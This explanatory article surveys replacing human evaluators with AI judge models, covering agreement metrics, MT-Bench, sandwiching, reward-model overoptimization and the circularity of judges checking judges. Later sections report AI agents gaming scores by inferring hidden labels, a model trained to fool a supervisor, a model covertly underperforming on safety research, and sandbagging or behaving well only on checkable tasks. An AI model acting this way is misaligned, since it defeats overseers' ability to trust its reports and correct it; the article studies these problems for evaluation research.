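# Replacing Human Evaluators with a Stronger AI Model, and Why Evaluation Still Depends on People

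## What do human evaluators do, and what would it mean to replace them?

Evaluating an AI system means finding out how good its outputs are. Sometimes a computer can do this alone, for example by running tests on a program that a model wrote or checking a multiple-choice answer against the key. But large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also write essays, summaries and medical advice. These tasks have many good answers and no simple rule for recognizing one, so researchers and developers have mostly asked people to read the outputs and rate them. Since 2023 they have increasingly asked another language model to do it, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". The model that does the scoring is the judge model, or judge, and the model being evaluated is the candidate model.

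Human evaluators do more than assign scores. If a strong enough AI judge could do everything they do, evaluation could run without them. It seems natural to choose a judge that is more capable than the model it evaluates. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen compares this to an exam, where one expects the grader to know more than the student.

### The work people do

The most visible part of a human evaluator's work is judging outputs. Raters may be experts with professional knowledge of the task, such as doctors reading medical answers, or crowdworkers whom a platform pays by the item. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in which people evaluated longer pieces of generated text. About 26% of the papers used yes-or-no judgments, 22% used comparisons between two outputs, and most of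 the rest used rating scales. The evaluations were typically small, with a median of three raters and 170 rated items among papers that reported these figures.

People can also give their verdicts in advance. In Huyen's example of fraud detection, a company could ask its analysts to review every prediction a model makes, or ask them to label a set of transactions once and then compare any number of models' predictions with those labels. An answer key written by experts works the same way.

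Before anyone can judge an output, someone has to decide what counts as good, such as whether a summary should be complete or short, or whether a cautious medical answer is better than a more informative one. People make these decisions when they choose the test items, write a rubric (a list of criteria with instructions for applying them) or prepare a reference answer (a worked answer for the evaluator to compare against). Researchers document this work less carefully than the scoring. Mei and colleagues found that 98% of papers named the qualities under evaluation, but only about half justified the choice or included guidelines for the raters.

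People also check whether other evaluators deserve trust. When researchers propose an automatic way of scoring text, they usually defend it by having people score some of the same outputs and comparing its results with those scores, which serve as the reference standard. Language model judges have increased the demand for this checking. Mei and colleagues found that the share of papers at EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, that used both a judge and human raters on the same qualities was 4% in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Where the criteria are partly moral or clinical, as in safety assessment and mental health, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats expert ratings as the standard a judge must meet.

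A judge model gives the verdicts in place of people. People usually still write the rubric and choose the questions, and the evidence that the judge works still comes from comparing its verdicts with people's. However, some developers now let a model draft its own scoring rules. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) includes this practice in its survey of the field.

### How a judge model works

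Li and colleagues write the process as *R* = *J*(*C*₁, …, *C*ₙ), where *J* is the judge, the *C*s are the outputs being evaluated and *R* is the result, which can be a score, a ranking or a selection of the best output. The judge is often a general-purpose model prompted for the task, but some developers train a model specifically for judging, often on human verdicts.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes examples of the prompts given to a model judge. The basic version tells the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also tells the model not to favor an answer because of its length, its position or the name of the assistant that wrote it. The model must then write a short explanation and finish with a verdict in a fixed format, so that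 a program can collect the results.

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and scores it, here from 1 to 10. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, Yan recommends comparison for subjective qualities such as tone and persuasiveness, and direct scoring for more objective questions, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source. The number of comparisons grows quickly as candidates are added, from 15 pairs for six models to 4,950 for a hundred. Single scores avoid that problem but can miss small differences, and they shift when the judge changes. Huyen points out that if an application's coherence score was 90% last month and 92% this month, the developer can't tell whether the application improved without knowing that the judge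 and its prompt stayed the same.

Either method can include a reference answer in the prompt. For mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues had the judge solve the problem separately, then gave it that solution as the answer key. In a small test, the judge accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without the key and in 3 of 20 with it. In pairwise judging, the order of the answers can also change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, two deliberately similar answers and then swapped them, it gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. To correct for this, they ran every comparison in both orders and recorded a win only if the same answer won twice.

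One reason to replace human evaluators with a model is to save money. Zheng and colleagues paid their human raters $20 for judging 20 questions, or about $1 per question. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that the list prices of 21 models used as judges ranged from $0.15 to $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input in April 2026. At the highest price, reading a 2,000-token comparison costs one cent. Models are also faster. A person may need hours to read a book before grading a summary of it, while a model needs seconds, so a developer can test every new version of a product instead of an occasional one.

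The other attraction comes from the limits of what people can assess. Huyen observes that most people can tell when a first grader's arithmetic is wrong, but few can do the same for doctoral-level mathematics. A bad summary is easy to reject if it reads like gibberish, but judging a fluent one takes fact-checking and sometimes specialist knowledge. As candidate models improve, fewer people can grade them, and a stronger model starts to look like the only grader available.

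### Agreement rate, kappa and correlation

To find out whether an AI judge can replace human evaluators, researchers compare its verdicts with theirs. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the reference standard. This rate is easy to compute but can be misread. Suppose a candidate model answers 100 questions, and experts find 80 of the answers right and 20 wrong. A judge that replies "right" every time would have an agreement rate of 80% while missing all 20 errors.

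Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking out the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both sides kept their overall proportions of "right" and "wrong" but assigned the labels at random. In the example, the experts say "right" 80% of the time and the judge 100% of the time, so by chance they would both say "right" on 0.8 × 1 = 80% of items and both say "wrong" on 0.2 × 0 = 0%. Kappa is therefore zero, because *p*ₑ is 0.8, the same as *p*ₒ.

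Another judge accepts 70 of the 80 right answers and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones. It also agrees with the experts 80 times out of 100. But it accepts 80 answers in total, so *p*ₑ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1. Yan reads values from 0.21 to 0.40 as fair agreement and from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate.

Real AI judges have shown a milder version of the same fault. Yan describes an early test in which GPT-3.5 checked whether summaries were consistent with their sources. It recognized more than 95% of the consistent summaries but only 30–60% of the inconsistent ones, which are the ones a checker needs to find if it is used to catch mistakes.

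When the verdicts are scores or rankings, researchers often report a correlation instead, typically Spearman's or Kendall's. Both run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely the judge's ordering of the outputs matches people's. They don't measure whether the scores are at the right level, so a judge that scores every output two points higher than people do still has a correlation of 1. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) warns that a judge that does well on any of these measures can still lead to poor decisions if it is used on outputs that differ from those in the test.

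### The MT-Bench result

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues released in June 2023, did more than any other comparison to establish judge models. They wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories including writing, mathematics and roleplay, and gave each one a follow-up. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, ranging from LLaMA-13B, a small model not trained as a chat assistant, to GPT-4.

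GPT-4 judged all the pairs of answers. For comparison, 58 people each judged at least 20 questions, following instructions similar to GPT-4's prompt, and cast around 3,000 votes in total. Zheng and colleagues call these people experts because most were graduate students and more skilled than the average crowdworker, which is a looser use of the word than calling a doctor who grades medical answers an expert.

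They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen evaluators, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

| | GPT-4 and a human rater | Two human raters | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| First question, ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Follow-up, ties left out | 85% | 82% | 50% |
| Follow-up, ties included | 66% | 67% | 33% |

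The 85% and 81% in the top row became famous, and people understandably took them as justification for replacing raters. Two people won't always agree on which essay is better, so the fair test of a judge is whether it agrees with a person as often as another person would. GPT-4 passed that test. When Zheng and colleagues showed raters GPT-4's reasoning in cases where it had disagreed with them, the raters found the reasoning sensible 75% of the time and were willing to change their vote in 34% of cases.

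The details make GPT-4's result less impressive. Leaving out ties meant dropping more than a third of the votes. Agreement was also only about 70% when two models were close in quality and nearly 100% when they were far apart, so a test with many uneven pairs will produce a high average. GPT-4's four-point lead over human raters comes partly from how agreement was counted, as Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. On first questions, GPT-4 matched the majority of human votes 85% of the time, and an individual rater did so 90% of the time. The 90% is best read as an upper limit, since a rater's own vote presumably counted toward the majority.

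Zheng and colleagues described the method as a "promising alternative to traditional human evaluations", but still called human evaluation the gold standard. The method came into use immediately. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), from the group behind the study, added MT-Bench scores assigned by GPT-4 to a public ranking of chatbots, alongside human users' votes. Nearly three years later, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) still cited the agreement of more than 80% as support for model judging.

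The study gave little evidence for replacing human evaluators in general. It covered the helpfulness of chat answers and, by its own account, largely neglected safety. It also tested only a few judges, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) notes that such results do not establish that the smaller models people run on their own computers are as reliable. The study showed that GPT-4 could give the verdicts on these questions, but only by checking them against human votes.

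Later judges are much stronger than GPT-4 was, but their MT-Bench figures look similar. Norman and colleagues tested 21 of them on the benchmark in March and April 2026 and found agreement rates of 79% to 85% with ties left out. The highest kappa was 0.51, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is moderate agreement on Yan's scale. The kappa appears to include ties, which partly explains the gap between it and the agreement rates. One likely reason the figures haven't risen is that human raters agree with one another only about four times in five, which leaves even an excellent judge little room to score higher.

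### How common judges are in 2026

Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, surveyed 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a test for language models. Among those from January to August 2024, 25.8% used a language model for scoring, compared with 35.5% in the same months of 2025 and 40.3% in 2026. The share that used direct scoring by people fell from 9.8% in 2024 to 4.7% in 2026, but the number grew from roughly 165 to 270 because the number of new tests more than tripled. These figures are approximate because Wang used a language model to classify the papers. The shares can also overlap, since one test can use several scoring methods.

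Research on long generated text shows a similar change. Counts by Mei and colleagues imply that about two thirds of such papers included human evaluation in 2024 and 43% in 2025. Half of the papers they read by hand used a judge model as well. Companies seem to use both. LangChain, which sells evaluation tools, surveyed 1,340 practitioners in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*. In that survey, 59.8% reported using human review and 53.3% a judge model.

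## How have stronger models stood in for human experts?

Judge models usually replace the people who score outputs. In research on scalable oversight, models have also replaced the experts whose answers count as correct. Researchers in this field look for ways to supervise an AI system that is better at a task than its supervisor.

To test a method for supervising an AI system, researchers need a way to tell whether the system did its task well. They therefore choose tasks with a known answer and hide that answer from the supervisor. The answer may come from a human expert, a stored answer key or a stronger model.

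### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed the standard design in 2021. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than most people but worse than experts, so that its ability is "sandwiched" between the two groups. Non-experts then try to get good work out of the model without asking the experts or reading anything they have written. The experts are involved only at the end, when they check the result.

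One of Cotra's examples was medical advice. A language model has read more medical research than any doctor, but it has also read a lot of bad advice online. The challenge is for people without medical training to get it to give only sound advice, without a doctor's help. If they can, their method might also work on tasks where no human expert exists. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes sandwiching as the dominant way to measure progress on oversight.

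An early critic of the proposal compared it to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but together they usually write a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer. People have had this problem for centuries without finding a good solution, so the critic expected it to be hard to solve with AI too.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test of the idea, in a simplified form. Participants answered two sets of multiple-choice questions with help from a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One set came from MMLU, a benchmark built largely from practice exams for students and professionals. The other came from QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Such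 a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five, so they had to rely on the assistant to find the information they needed.

Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the assistant and another 100 without it.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
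| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did about ten points better than the model alone, even though neither was reliable separately. The best strategies were fairly simple. Participants asked for individual facts before asking the whole question, restarted the conversation to see whether the model would repeat its answer, and asked for quotes from the story that they could look up.

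The experts in the last row took no part in the experiment, and the expert figure for MMLU is an estimate of what a committee of specialists would score. Bowman and colleagues scored the answers against the datasets' existing answer keys, so no expert had to check them. People still contributed as participants, and others had prepared the questions and keys earlier.

The results are less solid than the table suggests. Each column covers only four people, because Bowman and colleagues left out one participant per task who did far better than the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). They had a reason, since someone who outperforms the model is not a non-expert, but the exclusion also removed people whom the model might not have helped. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real supervisor of a superhuman system would not. Finally, the participants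 were overconfident. When the group's vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) later reanalyzed the data and offered a less encouraging explanation. On MMLU, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. This is consistent with people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers on the rest. That strategy raises scores without anyone catching the model's mistakes, and it stops helping once the model knows everything its supervisor knows. People probably also talk longer about harder questions, which could also explain the pattern. But Recchia and colleagues also ran two new studies of GPT-4, with participants who knew it was usually but not always right, and found no overall advantage for the oversight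 methods they tested. In one study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

### Replacing the non-expert too

Sandwiching experiments with human participants are slow. They take several weeks to set up, and a single hard question can take a participant tens of minutes. Bowman therefore suggested a faster version he called artificial sandwiching, in which a deliberately weakened model plays the non-expert. For example, a model that can read only a short stretch of text could question one that can read a whole book. Once the setup works, researchers can try a new oversight method in a few hours. Stored labels often replace the expert already, so this version needs no human participants, and people contribute only the dataset and the design of the experiment.

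Bowman doubted how much such experiments would teach. They give researchers no practice in working with real people, and they don't reproduce how a person's goals can differ from a model's. If the two models are a small and a large version of the same assistant, they may have the same goals. There is then nothing to oversee, because the small one should simply ask the large one for the answer and accept it.

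Researchers can deliberately add a conflict. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, so one of them has to mislead the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is a recent study of this method. A reader of Bowman's proposal suggested using chess instead. The expert would be a program like AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind trained to superhuman strength by making it play itself, and the non-expert would be a weaker chess model. The non-expert's assistant would be a copy of the expert that sometimes recommends a random move, or a losing move that looks harmless to a weak player. If the weaker model learned to play as well as the expert, it would have learned from an adviser it could not fully trust.

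This setup lets researchers control exactly how often the assistant misleads and measure how much that matters. But Bowman wasn't sure that learning from a noisy adviser captured what makes AI hard to supervise. Another reader pointed out that the original problem was to get a person's wishes into the model, whereas a chess program already has the player's goal of winning.

### A model in place of human preferences

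In another experiment from 2022, a model stood in for the people whose preferences a chatbot learns. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which reads an answer and returns a score. They first train the reward model on human comparisons, so that it gives higher scores to the answers people prefer, and then train the chatbot to get high scores. But a reward model is an imperfect copy of human preferences, and a chatbot trained too hard to raise its scores may start to produce answers that people like less. Measuring this effect properly takes a huge number of human comparisons, which are expensive.

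Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labels by using a model instead. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from an earlier OpenAI project and treated its scores as the ground truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. On these comparisons they trained smaller reward models, or proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score of its answers.

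They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favorite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers earn higher proxy scores. Both methods had the same effect on the gold score, which rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-*n*, the gold score *R* followed a simple formula:

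*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the optimization has moved the answers from what the model would originally have written. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The score climbs at first because the α term dominates, peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more answers than that makes the chosen answer worse.

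For reinforcement learning, the formula was *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*), which also rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-*n* formula to experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with 60,000, and its prediction held. Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls, rather than leveling off, because optimization produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Suppose longer answers were usually better in that data. The proxy would learn to reward length, and the language model would then write longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps. If the proxy's errors were only well-behaved random noise, choosing answers by its score would favor some that it overrated by chance, but the gold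 score would still rise.

The experiment shows what happens when a model optimizes against an imperfect copy of a judge, but it can't show whether the original judge was any good. If the gold model had overvalued length, the researchers would have counted longer answers as better. Gao and colleagues say the study's main limitation is that it leaves out a second gap found in real training, between the labels people give and what they want. The paper mentions a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The raters, whose judgments were the ground truth for that training, mistook this for a real grasp.

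Here the gold model replaced human labelers, so human judgment entered only indirectly, through the preferences the model had learned to predict. Other researchers soon made the same substitution. AlpacaFarm, a simulator that Stanford researchers released in 2023, used language models instead of crowdworkers to compare answers, although its developers still collected human comparisons to check the simulation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers training methods that use no separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgments instead of the gold score and finds that the reinforcement learning formula fits them well.

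The gold model is still in use, at a larger size. For *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used one with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how the amount of comparison data limits what optimization can achieve, which Gao and colleagues had not pinned down. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly as

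√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the optimization may use up. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. When data is the limit, returns fall off quickly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so it raises the achievable gain by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4. The largest dataset contained 300,000 comparisons, all labeled by the gold model, and it is hard to imagine anyone paying people to do this for an experiment of this kind.

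### Experiments without people in 2025 and 2026

Some recent sandwiching experiments have replaced every human participant with an AI model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a user asks an AI model to build a website but can't explain in detail what they want. The system breaks the job into small decisions and asks the user multiple-choice questions about each, allowing "don't know" and "don't care" as answers. It then writes a requirements document, and the experiment measures how well that document matches what the user wanted.

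In the main experiment, DeepSeek-R1 played the user. Zhou and colleagues gave it a target document describing what the user wanted, which a language model had written from information about a real website. A Qwen model played the expert and checked what share of the target's requirements appeared in the finished document. Across 37 test cases, asking structured questions instead of chatting freely raised that share from 36% to 55% when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the document, from 50% to 67% with GPT-5, and from 57% to 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

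Zhou and colleagues compared the simulated user with real users and tested the system with people. They also had people score some of the finished websites, and these judges also preferred the new method. These checks make the result more believable, but the main figures still measure how well one model recovered a document that another model had written.

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (Yoav, Juan V and colleagues, 2025) replaced even the models that act as supervisors with short programs. It used a simplified version of Codenames, a party game in which a player gives a one-word clue meant to lead a partner to the good words on the table and away from the bad ones. A language model gave the clues and a fixed program guessed. One supervisor computed the true score exactly, and others had built-in faults, such as ignoring two of the four bad words.

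The trained model reached an average true score of 3.29 with the exact supervisor but only 2.78 with the careless one, which estimated the score at 4.22. When the researchers also rewarded the model for fooling the supervisor, the true score dropped to 1.73, while the supervisor's estimate was still 4.00. They then added a second model that pointed out bad words the clue might lead to. This fully made up for the supervisor's carelessness, and the true score stayed at about 2.9 with or without that reward. It did not help a supervisor that detected the bad words but underrated the danger they posed. Because the researchers had written the faults themselves, they could tell exactly which ones each method fixed, which they couldn't do with human supervisors, whose faults nobody has listed.

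The most ambitious recent case also removed most of the human researchers' work. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a weak model stands in for humans, and a stronger one for the much smarter systems that people may one day have to supervise. The strong model learns from the weak one's labels, mistakes included. The aim is for it to do as well as it would have done with correct labels. A score called performance gap recovered measures the result:

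PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Here *w* is the weak model's accuracy, *s* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from it, and *c* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If these were 60%, 70% and 80%, the PGR would be 0.5.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning known methods on a set of chat comparisons and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Their best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) but less well on coding (0.47). The datasets already contained the correct labels, so the agents could get automatic scores as they worked. Anthropic chose the problem for this reason and notes that most questions in alignment research have no such measure.

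The agents also tried to cheat. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that some agents noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so they could ignore the weak model. Others worked out hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether their score went up. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. They found them by examining what the agents had done, and disqualified the entries. Even with an exact answer key, people had to check that the agents were solving the intended problem before the scores could be trusted.

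### Stipulated and real ground truth

In all of these experiments, the researchers decide in advance what counts as correct. Gao and colleagues used the gold model's preferences, and Zhou and colleagues used a generated document that no actual customer had asked for. This is a reasonable way to study how much of a hidden answer a method can recover, since the answer has to be fixed and known to the researchers but doesn't have to be right. Gao and colleagues would have learned much the same about overoptimization from a gold model with slightly odd preferences.

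When the goal is to measure a real system, however, evaluators can't simply assume that the stronger model is right. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a medical chatbot gives safe advice, and a stronger model approves 950 of its 1,000 answers. If the hospital stipulates that the stronger model is right, the chatbot is 95% safe by definition. But answers that the stronger model wrongly approved can still harm patients, and the hospital can't count those without another source of truth, such as doctors' reviews or what later happened to patients. A more capable judge may well make fewer mistakes, but the hospital would still have to measure how many it makes.

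Ground truth can come from something other than a human rater, such as the result of a chess game or a program's failure to run, and human experts don't always provide it. One reader of Cotra's proposal objected that sandwiching makes little sense for moral questions such as abortion, because experts and non-experts can disagree about them without either side lacking knowledge or skill. An experiment could still treat the experts' view as correct, but a model that learned to reproduce it would only have learned to agree with those experts.

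A method that works on stipulated truth also has to be tested in real use. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues tested only one method, and they suspect that the result was due to their simple way of reading the model's preferences. But they note that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents were using. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production.

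Experts can sometimes help evaluate a system on questions that none of them could answer alone. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) studies multiple-choice questions of this kind. A specialist who can't pick the right option may still know that a particular option is wrong, and researchers can combine many such rejections to estimate the system's accuracy. Each rejection carries less information than a full answer, but it comes from someone who knows that part of the subject.

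## Who checks the judge, if the judge must be built first?

A hospital could measure its AI judge's mistakes with an even stronger model, but then it would need to know how often that model is wrong. Huyen reports that some teams hesitate to use AI judges partly because having AI evaluate AI "seems tautological". That worry is justified when models are checked only against one another. But the evidence for a judge can also come from a more reliable source, such as a won game or a proof that a computer can check.

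### The circularity argument

Suppose a company's chatbot gives advice on car repairs, and the company wants a stronger model to grade the advice instead of mechanics. The argument against relying on that model alone has four premises:

1. A judge's verdicts count only if there is evidence that they are right. If the judge approves 90% of the answers, the company learns something about its chatbot only if it has reason to believe the judge.
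2. The evidence comes from people, from another model or from the world. Mechanics can grade some of the same answers, a second model can grade them, or someone can follow the advice and see whether the car starts.
3. Another model needs evidence of its own, for the same reason that the first one did.
4. At the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, no stronger model exists. Once a stronger one arrives, it is the model that needs evaluating.

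If all four premises are true, the evidence for a judge must eventually come from people or from the world. Mechanics could still check the judge on a few hundred answers and then let it grade thousands more, although there is a limit to how much labor this saves. But the company can't skip the checking because the judge is more capable. Even that belief rests on an earlier evaluation, in which somebody compared the models on questions with known answers or asked people which one they preferred.

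### When people can check the judge's reasons

The first premise has an exception. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes a language model that looks for bugs in a large program. A programmer might never find a subtle bug alone. But if the model points to the faulty line and gives an input that triggers the bug, the programmer can check by running the program on that input, whether or not the model has been right before.

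This check works only for bugs the model reports. If it reports none, the programmer has nothing to run and can't tell whether the program is clean or the model missed its bugs. A judge that approves 90% of a chatbot's answers has reported no problem in most of them, so the company still needs to know how often the judge misses one.

Leike's example relies on the broader principle that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. Computer science has a formal version of this principle. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP, but most researchers believe that some of these problems, such as large sudokus, can't be solved quickly. Leike sees the same pattern in sports, where spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and in shopping, where people can choose a smartphone they could never build. If the principle holds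 for AI, people could keep supplying evidence about models long after the models have surpassed them.

Leike acknowledges exceptions to the principle that checking is easier than doing. For example, signing your name is easier than working out whether a scribble is your signature. He also doubts that anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies are good. Even where checking is easier than doing, it can still be too hard. When OpenAI's o1 came out in 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao compared working with it to working with a mediocre graduate student. Huyen recalls people joking that if evaluating a model already took one of the brightest human minds, nobody would be qualified to evaluate the next ones. Experiments are needed to find out how far the principle holds in practice, and the answer probably differs from task to task.

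### Older judges and easier questions

The third premise doesn't seem to account for evidence that passes from one judge to the next. If mechanics tested last year's judge and found it reliable, perhaps that judge can test this year's, and no mechanic has to grade anything more.

Some arithmetic shows how much an old judge can establish. Suppose both judges mark each answer as right or wrong. Let *a* be the old judge's error rate, *b* the new judge's, and *d* the share of answers on which the two disagree. Then

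|*a* − *d*| ≤ *b* ≤ *a* + *d*

If the old judge is wrong on 10% of answers and the new one disagrees with it on 10%, the new judge's error rate can be anything from 0% to 20%. The new judge may have corrected all of the old one's mistakes, or repeated them all and added as many of its own. Comparing the two judges can't distinguish these cases, because they agree on 90% of answers in both.

The uncertainty also grows with each replacement. If every new judge disagrees with its predecessor on 10% of answers, the fourth replacement could be wrong up to 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Real judges would usually do better, but the company couldn't tell how much better from the judges' agreement alone.

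Mechanics could settle the matter without grading everything again. On each answer where the judges disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the new judge is right in a share *r* of these cases, its error rate is

*b* = *a* + *d*(1 − 2*r*)

With the same figures, the new judge has an error rate of 0% if it is right in every disagreement and 10% if it is right in half. The old judge saves the mechanics a lot of work, but they still have to check the one answer in ten on which the two judges disagree. The calculation also assumes that the old judge is still wrong 10% of the time, which may not be true if this year's chatbot makes new kinds of mistakes.

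Leike describes a more ambitious version of the same idea, called recursive reward modeling, in which people stay involved at every step. They first train an assistant on tasks they can reliably evaluate themselves. They then use it to help evaluate somewhat harder tasks, train a second assistant on those, and repeat the process with harder tasks. Leike says the difficulty is knowing when to trust the assistant, since it soon has to do work its supervisors can't evaluate directly.

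A judge that does well on easy questions may still do badly on hard ones, because it may make different kinds of mistakes on them. People who expect it to do well on both are trusting it the way they often trust experts. A car owner who has seen a mechanic fix the brakes will probably believe the same mechanic about a noise in the gearbox. Suppose 80% of the chatbot's questions are easy, and the judge grades 98% of the answers to those correctly but only 60% of the answers to hard ones. Its true accuracy is about 90%, but if the mechanics can grade only the easy answers, they will measure 98%.

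Leike suggests a way to get evidence on the hard questions too. Researchers introduce a flaw into a chatbot's answer, or have an AI system introduce one that is hard to spot. They then show an evaluator either the original or the flawed version, chosen at random, and record whether the evaluator finds the flaw. No expert has to grade the answer, because the researchers already know what the flaw is and which version they showed. In a study Leike presented, people found more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques.

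The method could test a judge model in the same way, but it would measure only how well the judge finds the kinds of flaws researchers think to plant. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, as Leike conceded about the flaws people had written for the summaries. An audience member pointed out that an evaluator might also learn to recognize signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself.

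### Stronger models that outsiders can't use

The fourth premise may hold for the public but not for a laboratory. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 722 mathematics manuscripts OpenAI published in October 2026 came from a model it had not released. A company in that position could use its internal model to judge the ones it sells.

This helps the company, but only one step further along the chain, because it still needs evidence that the internal model judges well and has no stronger model to provide it. Outsiders are worse off. If a company announced that its internal model had found a new chatbot's answers safe 97% of the time, an independent researcher couldn't repeat the evaluation or test the judge on answers with planted flaws. The public would have to take the company's word, and the company has a commercial interest in a good result. Researchers objected to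 the closed model behind the mathematics release, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). But they could at least read the proofs, while a safety score from a hidden judge would give them nothing comparable to read.

### Being able to judge and reporting honestly

A judge may recognize a mistake and still not report it. In an essay on using AI to automate AI safety research, Carlsmith separates this problem from ordinary failures of evaluation. In ordinary failures, people can't tell whether the AI's work is good, or training has taught the AI to get good marks by cheating, for example by bypassing the tests on a program, but the AI isn't working against anyone. The AI may instead be pursuing its own aims and deliberately sabotaging its work or withholding its best effort, which researchers call sandbagging.

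A more capable judge should recognize more mistakes, but it may not report them, and if it does hold back, its greater ability may make this harder to notice. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. That model was doing research rather than judging, but a judge that held back could be even harder to catch, since its whole output may be a score or a single word of approval.

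Comparing a judge with human raters checks it only on answers that people can grade. Leike worries that a model could come to know better than its supervisors which tasks they can check, and behave well only on those. Planted flaws offer some protection, as long as the judge can't tell them from natural ones.

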